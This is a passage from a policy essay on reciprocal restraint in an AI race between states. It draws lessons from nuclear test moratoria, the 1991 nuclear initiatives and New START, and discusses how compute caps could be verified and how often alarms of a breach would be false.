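Gorbachev also went further than Bush had asked. A summary in the papers of his adviser Chernyaev lists a one-year halt to nuclear tests and a cut of 700,000 in the armed forces. Gorbachev promised to reduce long-range warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 that a new treaty allowed, and to take 503 long-range missiles off alert. But some of these concessions gave up nothing new. The Soviets had already deactivated some of the missiles, according to a CIA report that appears in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear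 Initiative*.

Sokov and Potter estimate that the initiatives removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons, and they consider the reductions deeper than any treaty had achieved. Nobody could verify Russia's share because the two sides had exchanged no starting figures and agreed on no inspections. Russia's later statement that it had cut its stock by 75 per cent therefore meant little. From 1997 the two sides exchanged percentages through a NATO–Russia council, but this stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999.

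They also disagreed about what they had promised. Both planned to move some weapons to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could use the weapons, while the Russians took it to mean any site run by a particular department of the defence ministry, including some at naval bases. In 2004 Russia said the initiatives had been a goodwill gesture and no longer bound it, although it apparently went on destroying weapons. In 2018 it said the initiatives remained "fully relevant".

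The speed of the exchange supports Osgood's idea, but both governments had other reasons to make these cuts. Relations had been improving for years, helped by gestures such as Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing. Both governments also worried about who would control the Soviet weapons as the country broke apart, and an armed group in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. In his speech, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, Bush called the Soviet stockpile "less an instrument of national security, and more of a burden", whereas no government currently regards its best AI systems that way.

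The method worked less well later. In 2001 President George W. Bush proposed cutting the American arsenal by two thirds without a formal agreement, citing the 1991 example. President Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and the two countries signed a very short one. In 2013 Russia rejected President Obama's proposal for a joint declaration on lower limits because it left out missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

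### The case for conditional offers

A conditional offer can help a government even if first steps that require sacrifice are more convincing, because a matching condition limits what A can lose if B cheats, as in the first section's invented pledge. If the condition reduces A's loss from 4 to 0.5, A needs only one-third trust in B to hold back, instead of 0.8. Its original estimate of 0.5 is then enough, although it has learned nothing new about B.

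An offer can also be informative if accepting it would bind the state that made it. An aggressive government can safely make an offer that it expects its rival to refuse. It has more to lose from an offer that its rival could accept immediately and that would lead to inspections. If 90 per cent of restrained states but only 30 per cent of aggressive ones would make such an offer, receiving one would raise A's trust from 0.5 to 0.75.

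*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that a leader can reveal honest intentions simply by announcing them if markets respond with sufficiently costly adjustments. For example, if chipmakers cancelled factories because they expected a slowdown, a government that secretly wanted to race would hurt itself by announcing one. But chipmakers would cancel factories only if they took the announcement seriously, and a government can't count on that.

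Conditional offers are also easier to defend at home. In surveys by Aklin and colleagues, people favoured some conditions on their own country's climate pledge, though conditions made foreign pledges less persuasive. A leader who offers to slow AI only if a rival does too can tell domestic critics that the country will not fall behind. But unconditional steps can also win support. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Democratic leaders quickly applauded Bush's 1991 announcement, though they complained that it was overdue and too limited.

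Finally, a clear offer shows that at least one deal is available and makes the other side responsible for refusing it. In September 2025, for example, Putin offered to observe the main limits of New START for a year after the treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2026, if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" (Liang, 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. President Trump said the offer "sounds like a good idea", the Council on Foreign Relations reported.

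Putin's offer to extend New START revealed little about Russia's intentions. It required no restraint beyond what the treaty already required, and CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START* points out that the warhead limit would be hard to monitor without inspections. The American government had already concluded that Russia might have exceeded that limit in 2024.

New START expired without a formal extension. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of a six-month handshake deal, but days later an American official said he knew of no agreement to keep the limits (Libertarian Institute, *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia to Continue Compliance*, 2026). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

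Russia did get to blame Washington. In November 2026, Russia and its allies still publicly regretted that nobody had taken up its idea of keeping the New START status quo, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). But Washington had little reason to fear those governments' opinion. Refusing is politically harder when a government's own voters or allies want the deal.

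### Combining a small step with a larger offer

A state can take a small step unconditionally and offer a larger one on condition that its rival matches it. The small step is evidence of the state's intentions, and the condition limits what the state can lose. For example, suppose 80 per cent of restrained states and 50 per cent of aggressive ones would take the small step. The step alone would raise A's trust from 0.5 to only 0.62, but together with the binding offer described above it would raise trust to 0.83, just over the threshold. The 0.83 is correct only if the two choices are independent. If all the aggressive states willing to make the offer would also take the small step, the step adds no further evidence of restraint.

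The outside safety review in the invented pledge would do little to reassure B, because a government determined to win might also want safe models. A could instead admit B's inspectors to one large data centre for six months, whatever B did. If B did the same, both could open the rest of their largest centres. The cap on training runs could follow once the inspections were working. A state with a comfortable lead could risk a larger first step.

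Jervis recommends dividing a large exchange into smaller ones for a similar reason. Suppose A and B split their bargain into four equal stages, and A stops as soon as B races. A risks only 1 at the first stage, but can still gain 3 if B is restrained and completes all four. If A raced at the outset, it would gain at most 0.5 before the bargain ended. A therefore needs a trust of only about 0.29 to begin. An aggressive B might cooperate for three stages and race in the last, but A would still gain 1.25 overall. Dividing the bargain doesn't help if a breach at one stage could decide the whole race.

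The first step should also address what the rival fears. Sokov and Potter think Russia might respond to a new American nuclear initiative if it met specific Russian concerns, or at least did not make them worse. An American step on AI would similarly need to address the Chinese suspicion that a slowdown would protect the American lead. Being too eager is also risky, because a rival who thinks a state has no choice but to cooperate can demand more in return, as Jervis warns.

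When Gorbachev replied in 1991 with his own cuts, he also proposed talks on a binding treaty on tactical weapons, with verification, which could have made the exchange last. The United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon ceased to exist. Two governments using this approach for AI could take their first steps immediately and set a date for talks on inspections.

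## Conditional moratoria on nuclear testing

The nuclear powers have stopped testing weapons several times on condition that their rivals stopped too. Most of these moratoria, or declared temporary halts, rested on public statements alone, with no treaty or inspectors. The first collapsed in 1961 after almost three years. A narrower one in 1963 became a treaty within weeks. The Soviet moratorium of 1985 ended without the United States joining it, but those of the early 1990s continued despite tests by China and France.

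### Five promises

The first moratorium consisted of five statements, and Britain went along with the American ones:

| Date | Promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1958 | The Soviet Union stops all tests | It is free to resume if the others go on testing |
| 22 August 1958 | The United States will stop for a year once talks begin on 31 October | The Soviet Union does not resume |
| 7 November 1958 | The United States will hold off "for the time being" | The Soviet Union stops shortly |
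| 28 August 1959 | The Soviet Union will not resume | The Western powers do not resume |
| 29 December 1959 | The United States is free to resume, but will announce it first | None |

The Soviet Union announced its halt just after finishing a series of tests, when the United States was about to begin one. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that Moscow had put the halt "in bold headlines" and its right to test again "in small type". Khrushchev was more open with his Chinese ally, telling Premier Zhou in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958) that the Soviet Union could no longer be bound by its halt if other countries kept testing.

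The Americans went ahead with their test series. At the end of August, Khrushchev counted more than 30 American explosions since 28 April and declared that Western tests had released the Soviet Union from its promise. Arkadev (1958) forwarded his remarks to the United Nations in *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*.

Moscow probably gave up little by making the promise. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 382d (Special) Meeting*, CIA head Allen Dulles told the National Security Council that October he thought the Soviets had been ready to go on testing when they announced their halt. His brother John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, said they could not have expected the Americans to call off their tests, and he considered the announcement "phony". A halt is weak evidence of a state's intentions if it begins after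 the state's own tests and ends when its rival tests.

The American offer to halt testing also had escape clauses. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Eisenhower made his offer the next day, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). After the first year, he would renew the halt annually only if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress.

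Khrushchev replied that a year was exactly how long it took to prepare the next series of tests. He also objected that linking a permanent ban to disarmament let the United States block it, since the two sides had argued about disarmament for years without result.

### A breach in the first week

Both sides tested heavily until the talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet government then claimed the right to match American and British tests one for one, counting from the day in March when it had stopped. Its statement, sent to the United Nations in *Letter Dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative* (Sobolev, 1958), gave the number of American tests since that day as about 50. If the count instead went back to the start of testing, Allen Dulles estimated, the Soviets would have to make more than 80 tests to equal the American total. A country that is behind in AI could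 make a similar demand, for instance to train as many large models as the leader before both stop.

The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Notes on Pre-Press Conference Briefing* (1958) shows that by 5 November the White House thought the evidence of the tests was conclusive but did not plan to say so publicly. On 7 November, Eisenhower announced the tests in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). He said the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation to suspend its own, but that it would continue its halt for the time being. He added that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not stop shortly.

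Eisenhower had several reasons to hold back from testing. The talks had just begun, and the UN General Assembly had urged the parties not to test while they lasted. The United States had also recently finished a hurried series of its own tests. Another reason was the country's image. Burr and Montford report that in 1954 he had told his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

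The release clause allowed Eisenhower to resume testing after the two Soviet tests in November, but he chose not to. If he had, the moratorium would have ended in its first week. The Soviet Union did not test again until 1961.

Eisenhower's Atomic Energy Commission had a different worry, which its chairman, McCone, passed on to the White House in *Letter From McCone to Gray*. The Soviet Union had stopped testing but had not promised to continue the halt. The commission feared that if the talks dragged on, the halt would effectively become a permanent ban without controls. It wanted either a clear statement of American intentions or a final date for the talks.

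### Free to resume

Time reported that Eisenhower extended the testing halt to the end of 1959 over the objections of the commission and the Defense Department. Moscow pledged not to test and said it would be free of that pledge "only in the case of resumption of nuclear weapons tests by" the Western powers, according to *Atom Tests* (1959) in the New Zealand newspaper the Press.

The talks on inspection were going badly. The Geneva scientists had based their estimate of how well their system would detect underground tests largely on a single explosion, as Secretary of State Christian Herter admitted in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. American data from October 1958 suggested that the estimate was too optimistic, though Burr and Montford say that the new data were misleading. In December 1959, President Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the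 Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959) declared the United States free to test again.

From then on, the terms of the two halts no longer matched. The Soviet halt depended on what the West did, while the president could end the American one whenever he chose. Even so, neither country tested for another 20 months.

France, which was an American ally but had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) reports that the Soviet delegate in Geneva accused the United States and Britain of prolonging the talks so that France could test. After the fourth French explosion, in April 1961, he warned that further French tests might force the Soviet Union to resume testing.

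The text of the pledge leaves unclear whether the French tests released Moscow from it. France was a Western power, but it could hardly "resume" tests it had not begun. The Soviet Union also waited about 18 months after the first French explosion before it resumed testing, so the French tests look more like a justification than a cause. An AI pledge would raise the same question if, for example, a developer in an allied country trained a model above the agreed limit.

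### What each side had prepared

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so two days later. It carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest explosion in history. In the foreword to Ogle's book, the weapons scientist John Foster sees every sign of "careful and deliberate preparation". American intelligence learned of the announcement before it went out, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, but by then Washington could do little except draft a reply. The White House (1961) condemned the resumption, saying the fallout endangered every human being.

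In its announcement, the Soviet Union blamed Western military preparations over Berlin, the French tests, and an American plan to test underground. The last claim was partly true. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged Kennedy in February to resume testing if the talks failed, and in a July poll Americans favoured resuming by more than two to one. The Atomic Energy Commission was quietly preparing tunnels in Nevada and charging some of the work to an earthquake research programme. One of its officials warned that disclosure might suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith. In early August Kennedy decided to prepare for underground tests but not to carry them out until it was clear that he had done everything possible to get a treaty.

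Khrushchev was under similar pressure. At the end of July he told an American envoy that his scientists wanted to test and that the Berlin crisis had strengthened their case. Each government's preparations gave the other's military an argument for preparing too, as in the security dilemma.

Kennedy also had a strategic reason to wait. A scientific panel told him that no test was technically urgent, and that the Soviets could have tested in secret but there was no evidence that they had. He then asked its members whether they would resume testing underground if the Soviets would respond by testing in the atmosphere. Ogle records that Foster said yes, while Wolfgang Panofsky, the panel's chairman, and Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, said no. Bradbury explained that the Soviets could overtake the United States if they tested in the atmosphere while it tested only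 underground.

The United States was only partly ready when the surprise came. Los Alamos had five devices it could test almost immediately, and underground testing restarted in mid-September. But the country had dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific, and it did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. The atmospheric tests needed 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships, and their scientific director told Time that the team was doing in four months what normally took two years.

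An American working group had foreseen part of this problem in March 1958. It predicted that the weapons laboratories would decline at a rate that depended on how long a halt lasted and whether their staff believed it was permanent, according to a document published by the U.S. State Department. A government therefore loses more from a failed halt if it had trusted the halt to last. The moratorium covered only explosions, so neither side broke its word by preparing to test. Requiring notice of preparations as well would have reduced the advantage of surprise, but only if the other side could detect those preparations.

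### Kennedy's promise and the treaty of 1963

After carrying out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, the two sides returned to the idea of a complete ban. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) covers these negotiations in detail. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

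The United States might have been unable to ratify a complete ban in any case. In May a senator estimated that at most 57 of his colleagues would vote for the American proposal, ten short of the two thirds needed. A government scientist had told Congress that the proposed monitoring system would generally miss underground explosions below 1 kiloton in granite and below 20 kilotons in loose sediment. A country could also weaken the signal from a secret test by a factor of 200 or more by exploding the bomb in a large cavity.

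The way out came partly from Senator Thomas Dodd, a critic of the negotiations. On 27 May, he proposed offering the Soviet Union a ban on tests that contaminated the air or the sea, because the United States could already detect these from outside Soviet territory. If the Soviet Union refused, he wanted the United States to promise not to conduct such tests as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Thirty-three other senators co-sponsored his resolution.

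Kennedy made almost the same promise on 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington. He said the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, without his usual demand that underground tests stop too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Moscow on 15 July, initialled a text on 25 July and signed it on 5 August.

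Kennedy's promise probably had less effect than the speed of the agreement suggests. Neither side had tested in the atmosphere since December 1962, so he was promising to continue what both were already doing. Khrushchev had agreed to the talks two days before the speech. On the day of the speech, the British opposition leader, Harold Wilson, told reporters after meeting Khrushchev that the prospects for a partial ban were fairly good. Khrushchev's growing quarrel with China also gave him a reason to seek an agreement with the West. Still, he called the speech the best by any American president since Roosevelt, and it allowed him to respond to a friendly gesture instead of appearing to give in.

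The 1963 promise restricted much less than the earlier moratorium because underground testing could continue. The laboratories therefore kept their staff and sites, and neither government had to fear losing its skills while the other secretly prepared to resume testing. In 1958, the Atomic Energy Commission had recommended seeking a ban on atmospheric tests first, because it was practical and enforceable. Kennedy rejected advice to suspend underground tests as well. The Joint Chiefs, who opposed a complete ban, supported the treaty on conditions that included continued testing and better monitoring.

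The treaty's narrow scope also limited what it achieved. It ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, which Burr and Montford consider a major success for public health. But France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years, and underground testing became routine. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, although the people who began the talks had hoped a complete ban would slow it.

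### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

The next attempt began with confusion about whether it was conditional at all. In April 1985 the Soviet Union proposed a halt to start on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The official news agency seemed to say that it would stop whatever the Americans did. A message to an American research group said that a halt "could" begin if the other nuclear powers accepted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. In July Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, settled the matter by announcing that his country would stop alone. He then kept moving the end date:

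| Announced | How long the halt would last |
|---|---|
| July 1985 | To the end of 1985, or longer if the United States joined |
| January 1986 | To the end of March |
| March 1986 | Until the next American test |
| May 1986 | To 6 August |
| August 1986 | To the end of the year |
| December 1986 | Until the first American test of 1987 |

The United States conducted a nuclear test in April 1986, and the Soviet Union declared itself free to resume its own tests. Two weeks later the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and in May Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium instead. The United States carried out about 25 tests during the moratorium, including two in February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February.

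The Reagan administration argued that a country that relied on nuclear weapons for its safety had to test them, to keep them reliable and to develop new ones. It said it could not adequately verify a complete ban and that the Soviets had stopped only after finishing a busy series of tests. It also accused them of exceeding an agreed limit on the size of underground tests, a charge that many seismologists disputed. Reagan offered instead to let Soviet experts measure an explosion in Nevada.

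Memories of the moratorium that the Soviets broke in 1961 also made Gorbachev's 1985 offer less believable. Foster, who had advised Kennedy to resume testing, wrote his foreword to Ogle's book a month after Gorbachev's halt began. He noted the new Soviet moratorium and ended with Kennedy's remark that if the Soviets "fool us twice, it is our fault".

Gorbachev gave up more than Khrushchev to signal his intentions, because he kept his halt going for more than 18 months while his rival tested. But the halt could reassure Washington only about Soviet intentions, and much of the American case for testing rested on other grounds. A government that wants to continue even if its rival stops is not playing an assurance game, so reassurance will not persuade it to stop. Repeated extensions also weakened the threat behind the deadlines, since the Americans could test in April without losing the Soviet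 halt in May.

The moratorium's one lasting gain was in verification. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor each country's main test site with seismometers. That July, American scientists set up the first instruments in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. Khrushchev had dismissed inspectors as spies, but the Soviet government now allowed foreign monitoring without an agreement between the two governments. The stations weakened the argument that the Soviet Union would never allow the monitoring a ban required, though they could not prove that it would never cheat. They also gave seismologists better data on how well they could detect small explosions.

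### Why the 1990s moratoria lasted

Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991, and France followed in April 1992. In the United States, Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium in October 1992, shortly after what remains the country's last nuclear explosion. President Clinton extended it in July 1993 on condition that no other country tested first.

China broke that condition by testing within three months. Clinton ordered preparations for a possible return to testing, but the United States did not test. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and China continued testing until July 1996. Neither the United States nor Russia tested in response. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in September 1996, but it has never taken effect because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

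Like Eisenhower in November 1958, Clinton kept his promise even though he was no longer bound by it. He had less to lose than Eisenhower, because the Cold War was over and the United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out more than 1,700 tests between them. A few more explosions by China or France would not change the balance between the United States and Russia, which could both maintain their existing weapons with computer models and laboratory experiments. The condition in Clinton's promise covered every country, but in practice only a Russian test would have mattered enough to end the halt.

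More recently, governments have used reciprocity to loosen their commitments. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty to mirror the United States, which had signed but never ratified it. Russia said it would not test unless the United States did. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions, but President Putin asked officials for proposals on preparing for Russian tests.

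"Equal" could mean several things. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. If "equal" means matching explosions too small for others to confirm, a government could claim its condition had been met whenever it wanted to test.

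At that point neither the United States nor Russia had exploded a nuclear weapon since the early 1990s. Continued restraint may now be partly due to reduced readiness to test. Steeves writes in *America's Nuclear Test Readiness Posture* that after nearly 30 years it is uncertain how quickly, or even whether, the United States could resume testing.

### How far AI resembles nuclear testing

The wording of the conditions explains surprisingly little about which testing halts lasted. In 1958 and 1993, rivals or third countries broke the conditions, but the halts survived. In 1961, the United States had kept to its side, but the Soviet Union resumed testing anyway. In the halts that survived, both main rivals had already stopped and neither badly wanted to start again. In 1963, they could also keep testing underground. The promises helped the rivals maintain this situation, but Gorbachev's experience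 suggests that a promise cannot bring it about.

That is discouraging for AI in 2026, when developers in both countries have strong reasons to continue. AI companies sell the models they train, whereas nuclear tests earned no money. A testing halt also left both superpowers with large arsenals, so a country that cheated could gain an advantage but not disarm its rival. Governments that expect AI to bring decisive military power would see much more danger in a single breach and would find it harder to be as patient as Eisenhower was.

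AI training is also harder to detect than a nuclear test. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, and even an underground one causes tremors. A training run gives off no such signal. Outsiders can find many large data centres by their electricity use, but they cannot tell whether a busy one is training a new model or serving customers. Limits on AI therefore start out closer to a ban on underground tests, which negotiators failed to agree on in 1963, than to the ban on atmospheric tests that they did agree on.

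A surprise resumption might bring a smaller head start in AI than it did in nuclear testing. The United States was at a disadvantage in 1961 because it had dismantled its test sites, while the Soviet Union had kept its own ready. During a pause in AI training, both countries would still have their chips, engineers and data, and would use many of those chips to run existing models, so neither would need months to rebuild. That readiness would also make the pause easy to abandon, and each side could keep improving its training methods in the meantime.

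Following the 1963 approach, the two governments would start by limiting only what both can already observe. For AI, this might mean a cap on the largest training runs at sites they have declared to each other. Developers could continue training below the cap, as weapons laboratories continued testing underground, which would make the limit easier to accept but less effective at slowing the race. The governments would also need to agree in advance whether a run by an ally or a private company counted as a breach, so that neither could later cite one as a reason to abandon the limit, as the Soviet Union cited French tests when it resumed testing in 1961.

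## Defining the trigger and the risk of false alarms

A government that makes its restraint depend on a rival's has to decide beforehand what would count as a violation. Most evidence about AI would be uncertain, so the government also has to decide how sure it must be before it responds. If it requires too little proof, it could mistakenly end an agreement that both sides were keeping, but requiring too much could let the rival cheat without a response.

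### What a trigger has to settle

A trigger needs something observable, such as the number of operations in a training run, and a threshold for what counts as a breach. It also needs rules on who judges whether the rival has crossed the threshold, how long the judge may take, and how far the other state may go in response.

The invented pledge in the first section specifies an observable, a threshold and a judge. But its panel has no deadline for a decision, and A's only possible response is to drop its cap altogether. A run 1 per cent over the limit would have the same consequence as one ten times over it.

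Existing treaties offer little guidance on defining a trigger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* looks at arms control and environmental treaties and finds none that names specific conditions for ending it. Some let a member leave if it cites "extraordinary events", which lets the departing state decide for itself whether its reasons qualify. Other states may then reject those reasons, and the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper also warns that the conditions that best track the danger from AI are usually the hardest to check.

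### What a rival could see

Five observables come up most often for AI:

| Possible trigger | What a rival can see from outside | What it would need access or informants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The size of large data centres and how long they have been running | Whether the chips are training a model |
| Chip stocks | Factory output, most sales, large sites | Smuggled chips and small sites |
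| A model's tested abilities | The abilities of released models | The abilities of unreleased ones, and why a model improved |
| Automated AI research | Almost nothing | What the AI systems are working on |
| Internal use before release | Almost nothing | Which models the developer's staff already use |

Rivals can detect large computing sites more easily than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power). A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates rest on a single analysis of satellite images and assume that nobody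 is hiding anything. If a state tried to hide a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice.

Those sizes suggest which caps a rival could check. If an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would take about eight years to reach 10^27 operations, and one with 100,000 would take more than nine months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap of 10^24 operations, which the smaller site could break in three days. A high cap is therefore much easier to check, but it restrains developers less, and its effect weakens each year as they get more out of each operation.

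Stocks of advanced AI chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. But according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much.

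A model's abilities are closer to what governments fear, but they make a poor trigger. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests testing models for improvements that the permitted computation can't explain. But nobody can predict well how a given amount of computation and data will affect a model's abilities, and models are getting better at detecting tests. Scher concludes that a surprising score can justify only further investigation.

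Automated research is even harder to detect. About half of the technical advances behind two well-known models took less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no way to find all the clusters that small. A secret project that uses AI systems to do the research would also have fewer people who might talk to inspectors or become whistleblowers, since it needs few people besides those who run the chips.

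Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by asking a state to account for all its large-scale computing instead of searching for violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes this approach because it considers computing less intrusive to account for than electricity or algorithms. An unexplained gap in the accounts would then be the alarm. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could later check the owner's declarations.

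Much of this equipment is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that governments could already use physical inspection and power monitoring. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip meters and proof of what a training run involved, are still in development. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a simpler tool for finding smuggled chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance from the server.

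### How often an alarm is real

Suppose that B breaks its cap in 5 per cent of quarters. Inspectors catch 90 per cent of the breaches, but they also report a breach in 10 per cent of the quarters without one. Over 1,000 quarters, the results would be:

| | B broke the cap | B kept the cap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

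Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, are real. If A dropped its cap after every alarm, it would be wrong about two times in three, even though its inspectors are right 90 per cent of the time. Honest quarters are so much more common than breaches that even a modest error rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

The share of real alarms changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change | Breaches caught | Alarms that are real |
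|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 32% |
| B breaks its cap in 1% of quarters | 90% | 8% |
| B breaks its cap in 20% of quarters | 90% | 69% |
| A second, independent check has to confirm each alarm | 81% | 81% |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 98% |

The last row uses a standard that inspections of AI are far from meeting. It comes from *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which presents a design for detecting nuclear warheads on satellites. The target is 90 per cent detection, with at most about ten false alarms expected across the whole constellation and enough inspecting craft to follow up each one.

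The table also implies that the better deterrence works, the less likely an alarm is to be real. If the threat of losing A's restraint reduces B's breaches of its cap from 5 per cent of quarters to 1 per cent, only one alarm in 12 is real. The risk of a false alarm also accumulates over time. If both states comply and each checks the other every quarter with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, there is a 92 per cent chance of at least one false accusation within three years.

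A strict limit on false alarms can also help a country cheat. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) examines inspections that must keep false alarms below 5 per cent. The inspected country can arrange its reactors so that innocent readings look more suspicious. The inspectors then have to raise the threshold for an alarm to stay within the limit, so they miss more real violations. A state could do the same with AI by making ordinary work for customers look like training.

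### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over what was probably a false alarm. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each country estimated the size of the other's tests from seismic waves. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations because some explosions at its Semipalatinsk test site looked larger than the limit.

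Much of the excess came from a mistake about geology. American scientists had worked out how a bomb's size relates to its seismic signal largely from their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the site weakens the waves. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is older and colder and weakens them less, so the same bomb gives a stronger signal there. An uncorrected difference of 0.3 on the magnitude scale makes an explosion look roughly two and a half times as large as it is, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like one of 250. American analysts did allow for the geology, but many seismologists thought they allowed too little, and in 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates.

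More measurements of the same kind could not have exposed the mistake, because the waves from every test at the site passed through the same rock. A second check helps as much as the table above suggests only if its errors have different causes from those of the first.

The estimates also varied at random. If they can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a state that tests at exactly 150 kilotons will seem to break the limit about half the time. Treating only estimates above 300 kilotons as violations would remove nearly all of those false alarms, but a state could then often test well above the limit without triggering an alarm.

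The two governments made progress when they measured each other's explosions directly in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American scientists took instruments to Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists took theirs to Nevada. The results supported the seismologists who had argued that the geology was inflating American estimates. The governments agreed on new verification terms in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they signed it.

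Washington and Beijing could try something similar before they rely on any alarm about AI. Each would carry out a training run of a known size at a known site, and the other would estimate its size from outside. Both would then learn how large their errors were.

### How one misreading spreads

Tit-for-tat is the best-known rule for responding to a rival. A state following it begins with restraint and then copies the rival's previous move. The rule won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but in those tournaments each program knew exactly what the other had done.

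Suppose that A and B both follow tit-for-tat, and that in round 1 B mistakes A's restraint for a breach:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Restrains | Restrains | Races | Restrains | Races |
| B | Restrains | Races | Restrains | Races | Restrains |

B races in round 2 to punish a breach that never happened. A punishes B in round 3, B punishes A in round 4, and this continues until there is another mistake, though both states can honestly say they were only responding.

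If mistakes keep happening, each state ends up restraining itself half the time. Let x be the share of rounds in which each restrains, and e the share in which each misreads the other. A state restrains if it correctly sees restraint or mistakes a breach for restraint, so

x = (1 − e)x + e(1 − x)

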